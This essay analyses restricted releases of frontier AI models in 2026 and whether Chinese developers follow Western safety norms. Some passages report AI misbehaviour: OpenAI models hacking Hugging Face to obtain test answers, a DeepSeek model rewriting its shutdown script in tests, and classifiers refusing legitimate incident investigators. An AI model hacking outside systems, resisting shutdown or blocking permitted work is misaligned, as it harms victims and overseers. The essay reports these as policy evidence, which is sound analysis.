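Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that received the model, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, mostly to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

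Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old. Attackers could use the same skill, and Anthropic expected other AI developers to reach this level before long, perhaps including some that would not release their models safely. It therefore held the model back for a while so that defenders could start their repairs first, although developers usually cite the prospect of a rival catching up as a reason to carry on.

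A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model confirms that the RSP required none of this. Anthropic had dropped hacking from the policy in February, and it judged that the catastrophic risks the policy still covered remained low. It could therefore have released the model without breaking a published rule, and the RSP would not require it to withhold a similar one.

### OpenAI's earlier programme

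OpenAI had anticipated the same problem in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published on 10 December 2025. It reported that its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company was planning as though each new model might reach its High threshold for hacking, and it promised a programme that would give qualifying defenders more access than ordinary users.

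OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code might come from the code's owner or from someone planning to attack it. Blocking such requests obstructs honest security work, but answering them all helps criminals. OpenAI therefore filtered ordinary users' requests more strictly and relaxed the limits for people and organisations it had reason to trust.

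Anthropic's restriction cannot have given OpenAI the idea of vetted access. Anthropic may have borrowed from OpenAI, since in April it promised its own verification programme for security professionals. But the companies could easily have arrived at similar answers separately, because their models became good at hacking within a few months of each other. OpenAI also wrote that it was discussing these dangers with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped companies prepare for biological misuse.

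Anthropic did go further by withholding an entire model from ordinary customers, and OpenAI publicly rejected this strictest part of Anthropic's example. OpenAI's cybersecurity plan that April began with "democratizing cyber defense" and, according to TechInformed, opposed both unrestricted release and limiting the best models to a few selected organisations. Microsoft had similarly rejected Google's restraint on military work in 2018.

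There is less evidence about other American developers. Google used Anthropic's restricted model as a Glasswing partner, but the partnership put no limit on Google's own models. Meta and xAI were not among the named partners. There is no clear public evidence that any of the three held back a model because Anthropic had.

### Two versions of one model

Anthropic withheld this level of ability from the public for 63 days. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners, a group that had just grown by about 150 organisations, according to Engadget. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 came without the safeguards against hacking.

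Fable's safeguards are classifiers like those Anthropic introduced for biological weapons in 2025. If a request looks dangerous, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests. Even a low rate can affect many honest users. If, for example, the classifiers intervened in 4% of a million sessions, and 1,000 of those 40,000 sessions involved real attempts at misuse, users in the other 39,000 would get a weaker answer for no good reason.

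Anthropic has kept this arrangement. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, and vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with fewer restrictions. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

OpenAI has settled on a similar approach. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that approved organisations could use versions of GPT-5.6 with relaxed safeguards. Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 compares that model with a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber. In August, OpenAI extended its programme to companies that build security products for others (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

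Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both still offer vetted access, but the public no longer waits long for a version of their best models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same day, and OpenAI planned to give paying customers GPT-6 Astra within days of the first users getting it.

### Restrictions the government wanted

Two of the restrictions in 2026 were not the developers' idea:

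| Model | Restriction | Who wanted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations only | Anthropic | 63 days until the public got Fable 5; Anthropic never released the Preview itself |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unavailable to everyone | US Commerce Department | 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved companies | White House offices | 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July |
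| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations only | Anthropic | Still in force |

Three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreigners from using that model and Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export-control law, which normally governs the transfer of sensitive technology. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the order.

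The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in its tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

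Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI called the limit voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported. But Sam Altman told staff that the government would be approving customers one by one, according to The Information. The order against Anthropic had also shown what could happen to a company that displeased officials. OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*. The government dropped the restrictions after testing by the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

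OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is poor evidence of voluntary imitation, despite its resemblance to Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic may still have influenced it indirectly. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, so they were evidently judging it against Anthropic's model. Anthropic had also shown them a way to respond by releasing its model first to a few trusted organisations. If so, the example spread because the government adopted it, while OpenAI's management still preferred fewer restrictions.

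### Caution, marketing or commercial advantage?

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos and suggested that the hype was a way to keep advanced AI in the hands of a select group, Neowin reported in *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, so he had his own reasons to play down its product. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* pointed out that critics had said much the same about OpenAI and GPT-2.

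Anthropic gave stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI ever had for GPT-2. It described specific flaws in widely used software that maintainers had already fixed. Simon Willison, an independent developer who was not among the trusted partners, found the risks credible and thought that extra time for defenders was "a reasonable trade-off". Publicity about a model's dangers can still help sell it, even if those dangers are real.

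Restricting access also gives the developer and its chosen partners an advantage over everyone else. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now had powerful ways to break into almost every well-known software project. Platformer added that thieves had much more reason to steal the model. Just Security reported that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. It expected the restriction to slow the spread of such hacking abilities but not prevent it.

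Some of the safeguards protect Anthropic's business as well as the public. One of Fable 5's classifiers screens for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic argues that the copy might lack safeguards, which is plausible, but any company would want to stop competitors from copying its best product.

It is harder to say what Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos Preview. For nine weeks it did not sell its best model to most of its customers, but it may not have had enough computing power to serve them all. When it released Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once capacity allowed. The $100 million of free use also overstates the cost, because Anthropic valued it at its own prices rather than at what the computing cost. Keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect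 attacks probably lost Anthropic some goodwill. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the change had "real costs for us with customers".

### The investigators whom Claude turned away

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company discovered how much these safeguards can obstruct a defender. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which were looking for the answers to a test OpenAI had set them.

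*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that Hugging Face's security team first asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyse the records of the attack. The records contained real attack commands, and the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers to reconstruct the attack.

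David Sacks, a White House adviser, thought the episode showed that the limits were pointless. In a post that SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted, he argued that stopping American models from doing a task that Chinese models would readily do only made the United States less competitive. This someone-else argument is persuasive for the task Hugging Face needed done. The safeguards had kept Hugging Face, the victim, from using Claude, while the models that attacked the company belonged to a developer that was testing them with fewer safeguards, as Axios explained in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

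But GLM's success at reading the records of an attack does not show that it could match Mythos at finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. The Stack reported that Hugging Face also valued being able to run the model itself, because no stolen passwords or other sensitive data had to leave its systems. A Claude model running on Anthropic's computers would not have provided that benefit, however few requests it refused.

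Vetted access is supposed to solve Hugging Face's problem, but an organisation has to arrange it before an emergency. That July, only a limited set of approved organisations could use Mythos 5. The wider programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August and October should leave fewer defenders with the same problem.

Anthropic has also accepted part of Sacks's reasoning. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging how serious it is when someone gets past a model's safeguards. One of the four criteria is how much the user gains over existing tools, including weaker AI models. If those tools can already do the same thing, the score is low. Anthropic's 2023 policy had ruled out this kind of allowance.

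### Why vetted access is easier to copy than a pause

A developer that gives a model only to approved users can still train the next one, and can charge those users for access. Anthropic released a stronger model nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, which its partners had been testing in the meantime. Once their free use ran out, partners were to pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million they received, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5.

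A developer that paused training would have nothing new to sell. Vetted access gives banks, software companies and governments the new model early, so some of the most valuable customers have reason to support the restriction. The customers who lose are mostly members of the public and smaller firms, and they can usually buy a slightly weaker version. OpenAI could therefore run a programme like Anthropic's without giving up much, and it had already chosen to do so before Anthropic withheld anything.

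## Do Chinese developers adopt safety norms set by Western labs?

Chinese developers had adopted much of the wording of Western safety commitments by the end of 2024, but for most of the next two years they published few test results and no frontier safety frameworks. In the second half of 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax each limited a model or delayed opening it, and DeepSeek set conditions for publishing the weights of its strongest future models. Pressure from Beijing and advice from Chinese experts explain these steps at least as well as the example of Anthropic or OpenAI does.

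### What Chinese companies promised

Zhipu, now usually called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. MiniMax and another start-up, 01.AI, joined later. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and argues that these companies' absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested.

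In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and 16 of the 17 had not signed at Seoul. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that takes guidance from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the effort. Singer's comparison shows that the two texts match closely on most points but differ on the central one:

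| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Expert attacks on the model to find severe threats | Much the same |
| Openness | Publish what models can and cannot do | Much the same |
| Organisation | Set up internal structures for the security of advanced models | Much the same |
| Red lines | Companies identify unacceptable risks and plan what to do if a model reaches them | Not the focus |
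| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More comprehensive security requirements |
| Open-source projects | No specific promise | Adopt appropriate safety measures |

Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because their language is similar and sometimes identical. This is good evidence that the form of an international norm reached China. But governments organised the Seoul agreement, so Anthropic deserves at most indirect credit. The Chinese version also played down red lines, the part most likely to stop a release. Singer suggests that they may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after a crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic.

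Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Mandarin generally uses the same word for safety and security. So where the English translation says AI "safety", a company could read the promise partly as one to protect its data and servers.

Companies renewed the AIIA commitments in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that the new text put slightly more emphasis on the risks of advanced models, but that DeepSeek had not signed it. It also found that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance outside China was patchy.

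### A framework from researchers

The first detailed Chinese framework came from outside the leading commercial developers. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an organisation that studies AI safety in China, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It has "red lines" that a model should not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Google DeepMind also sets warning levels below its thresholds.

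The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Its safety group, AI45Lab, recommends repeating such tests periodically and has since updated its own tests.

Both the framework and the tests show Western influence. AI Frontiers reports that the framework built on international practice and that the laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Chinese researchers had previously done little research on some of these dangers, such as strategic deception. Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese and Western researchers were converging on the same risks and methods. This fits the professional route that DiMaggio and Powell described.

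However, the framework did not bind Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed five frameworks among eight companies in November 2025, all from Western firms. None of the twelve developers on METR's list was Chinese either. The following summer, two years after Z.ai made its promise at Seoul, the institute still found no framework from the three Chinese companies.

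### Nine test results for 857 models

Chinese companies have also published very little safety information about individual models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published safety test to a specific model in 31 cases, and in only nine of those (1.1% of all releases) was the result available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. For the other 13, the company had disclosed something, but not a result that SemiAnalysis could tie to the model.

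The count probably makes the companies look worse than a count of their best models would. The average of 95 releases per company suggests that the count includes many minor versions, and the earliest releases came out before any developer had a frontier safety framework. A fair comparison would apply the same method to American companies. But even if all nine results available at launch were for flagship models, the companies would have averaged only one each in more than five years.

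Companies may also have run tests without publishing them, and the government sometimes knows more than the public does. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025, a think tank under the industry ministry published evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine medium risk. Most of the reported results were anonymous, so customers could not use them to choose a safer model, and the companies had little reason to compete on safety.

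The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products.

### What DeepSeek's policy changes

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest English account. The policy covers hacking, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will rate each new model separately in these four areas, and the rating determines what it must do before publishing the weights:

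| Tier | Ability in a given area | Conditions for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines |

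TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will approve the release of a model's weights separately from the model's use on its website and API, because it can filter requests only on its own servers. If it plans to release a model's weights, it will therefore test the model without those filters.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article on the technology site Zhidongxi. Concordia AI published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the filters on and 40% with them off. People who download a model get it without the filters.

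If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not release the model. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report from the Chinese news portal Ifeng, adds that the company could substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability. The policy is a real constraint on paper, but like the American frameworks, it leaves the decision with insiders. The committee must have at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including security, legal, product and operations. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy leaves the ratings to experts instead of setting numerical cut-offs, and that DeepSeek has not promised to make its full analysis of an L3 model public.

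### How the tiers depend on rivals

DeepSeek's tiers are relative, so a rival's release can change how the company must treat a model. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80 and DeepSeek's new model scores 70. The new model is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then publishes the weights of a model that scores 72, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs that approval.

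The table would let DeepSeek release the weights of a model after only its usual assessment if another company had already released a stronger model in the same area that was past a red line. This is effectively a competitor clause, and it resembles Meta's rule about whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. It makes some sense, because a second, weaker open model adds little danger. But it means that the least careful company that publishes weights could lower the requirements for DeepSeek.

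The same arithmetic could make American restraint matter more. DeepSeek compares its models with leading closed ones that customers can reach through an interface. Suppose the developer of the closed model that scores 80 offers it only to approved organisations, and the best version that anyone can buy scores 68. DeepSeek would have to decide whether models for approved users count. If it counts only the version on general sale, its own model becomes L3, and it needs documented evidence of a safety margin before it can publish the weights. Anthropic's and OpenAI's vetted access would then tighten DeepSeek's rule, whether or not DeepSeek approved of the practice.

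DeepSeek has also promised to publish a model card, a short report on a model and its risks, with every general-purpose release. The card must list the risks DeepSeek assessed and explain why it released the model. Outsiders should soon be able to check whether DeepSeek keeps this promise, which they could not do with the AIIA commitments. The policy is only days old, so there is no record yet of DeepSeek giving anything up to follow it. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the business news service Yicai, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will strictly keep their own promises when safety conflicts with profit.

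### What Chinese developers released in 2026

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June, while Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off on the US government's orders. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 matched systems like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on their own. This looks like a clear example of the someone-else argument, since users who had lost an American model could download a Chinese one.

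But Opus 4.8 was not one of the suspended models, and Anthropic considered it safe enough to answer the requests that Fable's safeguards had blocked. Z.ai had therefore released an open model roughly as capable as one Anthropic was already selling to everybody. This was a weaker challenge to Anthropic's restrictions than its timing made it seem. Z.ai did go further than Anthropic in one respect, because nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2 if it proves more dangerous than expected.

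Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model ranked first on a leaderboard for designing web pages and interfaces, and Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed companies to release the weights of such a capable model.

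In August, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks before publishing them. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, called this a "staged model release", which is close to OpenAI's name for its approach to GPT-2. A short delay gives outsiders a chance to find serious problems in the hosted version before the developer publishes the weights, which it cannot undo. But two weeks is little time, and OpenAI took nine months over GPT-2, a far less capable model.

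Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best example of a Chinese developer giving up some capability. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one.

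Leaving material out of training suits open weights better than Anthropic's classifiers do, because a user who downloads a model can run it without the classifiers, but a technique the model never learned is missing from the weights themselves. The protection is incomplete, since users can train the model further on the omitted material. Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, so it evidently did not consider the model's remaining ability a reason to keep them private.

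MiniMax launched its flagship M4 in a limited release at the start of December. The launch is too recent to show whether the limit will last, or whether MiniMax would have kept it if customers had pressed for wider access.

### Pressure from Beijing

Chinese law requires companies to submit some AI services for government review before launch. Officials check for bias, unreliable answers and departures from "core socialist values", among other things, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Companies are therefore used to testing models for the state, but the criteria do not explain why Moonshot would remove material about cyberattacks.

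More recent government action may better explain Chinese developers' restraint in 2026. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that the options went as far as barring public release. The following month, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights. The timing suggests a connection, but the ministry was concerned with foreigners' access, and Z.ai eventually released the weights to everyone.

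By late October, Beijing had also drafted export controls on AI. CNAS thought they might signal a shift away from open weights, but Concordia AI headed its analysis "not the end of open weight". Later events have so far supported Concordia AI's view. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights the week after that analysis, and DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights in December.

Webster points out that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so its officials evidently did not regard the earlier releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July that countries should encourage openness, but he also called for controllable AI and better protection against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance openness and control. The Trivium China Podcast similarly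 describes Beijing as weighing competitiveness, security and controllability.

A developer that expects rules but does not know what they will be has a good reason to show some caution now, because it might persuade officials that strict rules are unnecessary, or at least influence what they write. Industry has influenced Chinese rules before, according to Singer, who traces those on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to proposals and a pledge from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020. This incentive can explain both DeepSeek's policy and Z.ai's delay, though neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot was among the companies named as attending the ministry's meetings.

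### Advice from Chinese experts

The clearest influence on the text of DeepSeek's policy is Chinese. Its red-line categories refer to the second version of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek had also hired Concordia AI to test its model, which gave Concordia a direct way to influence the company. The policy came out eight days after the test results, too soon for them to have prompted the whole document, but DeepSeek may have known about them earlier.

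The tiers also resemble proposals from Chinese legal scholars. At a roundtable convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control. Developers would register basic open-source technology, submit advanced technology for a security assessment and generally keep the most sensitive technology closed. Cheung and Wang report that another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing weights that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. By late July, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster was explaining tiered control to the public.

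DeepSeek may therefore have been following expert opinion, preparing for regulation or both. The two are hard to separate in China, where scholars help draft proposals for the government and a ministry guides the main industry alliance.

Some Western influence probably came through the same people. The Shanghai framework drew on foreign practice. DeepSeek's four areas are the same four that the European Union requires developers to address, and "systemic risk" is also the EU's term. DeepSeek could have taken these from European law, which applies to companies that offer advanced models in Europe, or from Chinese researchers who had read it. Either could have happened without Anthropic or OpenAI going first, although both companies' frameworks had helped shape what the regulators asked for.

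### Sanctions and sales

American threats are a less convincing explanation. After Kimi K3's launch, a White House official accused Moonshot of distillation, or training on the answers of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Lawfare. The Entity List restricts which foreign organisations can buy American technology. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese participants at that month's conference named export controls and such listings as their main grievance, so they took the threat seriously.

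Washington's complaint about Moonshot was about copying, and leaving cyberattack material out of the training data would not address that. Moonshot might still have hoped that making its next model worse at hacking would improve its reputation there. But it kept publishing its models' weights, which gave its American critics the most reason to worry about misuse.

Commercial motives explain delays in releasing weights better than caution does, especially when the delays are short. Until a company publishes its model's weights, it is the only seller of that model. Z.ai waited two weeks to release GLM-5.3's weights, close to Moonshot's routine delays of 11 days for Kimi K3 and 12 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without a published test result that Z.ai was waiting for, the delay is weak evidence of caution.

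Developers can also have commercial reasons for longer restrictions on their models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has published the weights of most Qwen models but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its interface. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese reports of a dispute inside Alibaba, where the technical team wanted to publish everything and managers gave more weight to revenue. Counting closed Chinese models would therefore overstate how widely developers had adopted a norm of careful release.

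Chinese developers also have strong reasons to release their models openly. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, but that the success of DeepSeek's R1 convinced its leaders that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from its interface. Li also said that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's interface, so Zhipu needed open weights to enter the American market. This is the clearest first-hand account of one Chinese developer copying another, in this case by adopting its openness.

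### Compliance duty or converging practice?

Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies' safety work is mainly compliance with what the government asks for. The companies signed commitments that a ministry's alliance had organised, and disclosed little to the public afterwards. The Future of Life Institute attributed their framework ratings largely to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek explained in an earlier document how it filters its training data, and Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* notes that Beijing was stepping up its oversight of the industry at the time.

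On this view, companies will work on what officials care about, and officials have had other priorities. Issue 24 of AI Safety in China described a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

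Chinese readers may also be skeptical of Western warnings. LeiTech, a Chinese technology outlet, asked whether safety reports had become a marketing tactic, since a company that calls its model dangerous also advertises how capable it is. If Chinese developers see Anthropic's caution as publicity, they could ignore its safety reports or publish similar ones to promote their own models.

Singer and AI Frontiers argue that Chinese and Western safety practices are converging. Chinese companies' promises resemble those made at Seoul, and Chinese laboratories now test for many of the same dangers as Western ones. Developments in 2026 have strengthened this case. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter report that China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks in September, and that ByteDance set up a safety department. DeepSeek now has a policy with thresholds, red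 lines and a committee. But AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that safety remained secondary to development and growth in Chinese policy.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about companies' motives and the second is about their actions. A company may run a useful test solely because officials expect it to. But motives affect how long the practice will last. If Chinese developers are mainly complying with official expectations, Beijing could reverse the trend by changing its priorities, and a Western company that abandoned its own framework would have little effect on them. If their researchers have come to share Western researchers' worries, the practice should survive a change in policy more easily.

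The evidence so far favours compliance as an explanation for the companies' formal promises, and professional influence as an explanation for their testing methods. There is less evidence about the newest restrictions. Moonshot said it filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, and no known rule required it to do so. That makes the model the strongest sign of voluntary restraint by a Chinese developer. But Moonshot had no obvious Western example to follow, since Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly restricted who could use a model's hacking skills instead of removing them.

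### What open weights do to restricted release

A norm of giving only vetted users access to a model works only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that others can then modify the published model to bypass its built-in safeguards. GPT-2's staged release faced the same problem in 2019, but a model whose weights are published today may be much more dangerous.

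The protection that American companies provide therefore depends on how far ahead they are. David Sacks said in June that the United States led China by only six to nine months. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so if that lead also applied to hacking, an open-weight equivalent could be expected between October 2026 and January 2027. The lead may be longer for offensive hacking, because Webster cites an analysis by the American and British governments that found recent Chinese models lagging significantly there. Either way, vetted access gives defenders months to repair their software but does not permanently keep the hacking ability from attackers.

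Some Chinese developers think publishing weights changes less than this suggests. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to use the largest models at a scale that threatens national security. This argument is reasonable for individuals but less reassuring about criminal groups and smaller states, since Hugging Face was able to run GLM 5.2 on its own computers when it needed to. DeepSeek argues that open models also help defenders, who can run them locally and use them to build new safety tools.

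Restraint by most Chinese companies would not be enough, since one open release is available to everyone. DeepSeek's tiers also reduce its own obligations after such a release. A norm of restricted release would therefore work only if every capable developer followed it or a government enforced it. Lawfare predicts that Beijing will eventually restrict very capable open models, because criminals will use them in attacks that embarrass the Communist Party. According to analysts in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026), regulation might change soon as models like GLM-5.2 catch up with the best.

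If the Chinese government required developers to withhold their most dangerous models, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, the developers would be obeying their government rather than following the American companies. The American example might still matter, because if those companies had shown how to sell a restricted model profitably, Beijing could ask its developers to do the same without ruining them.
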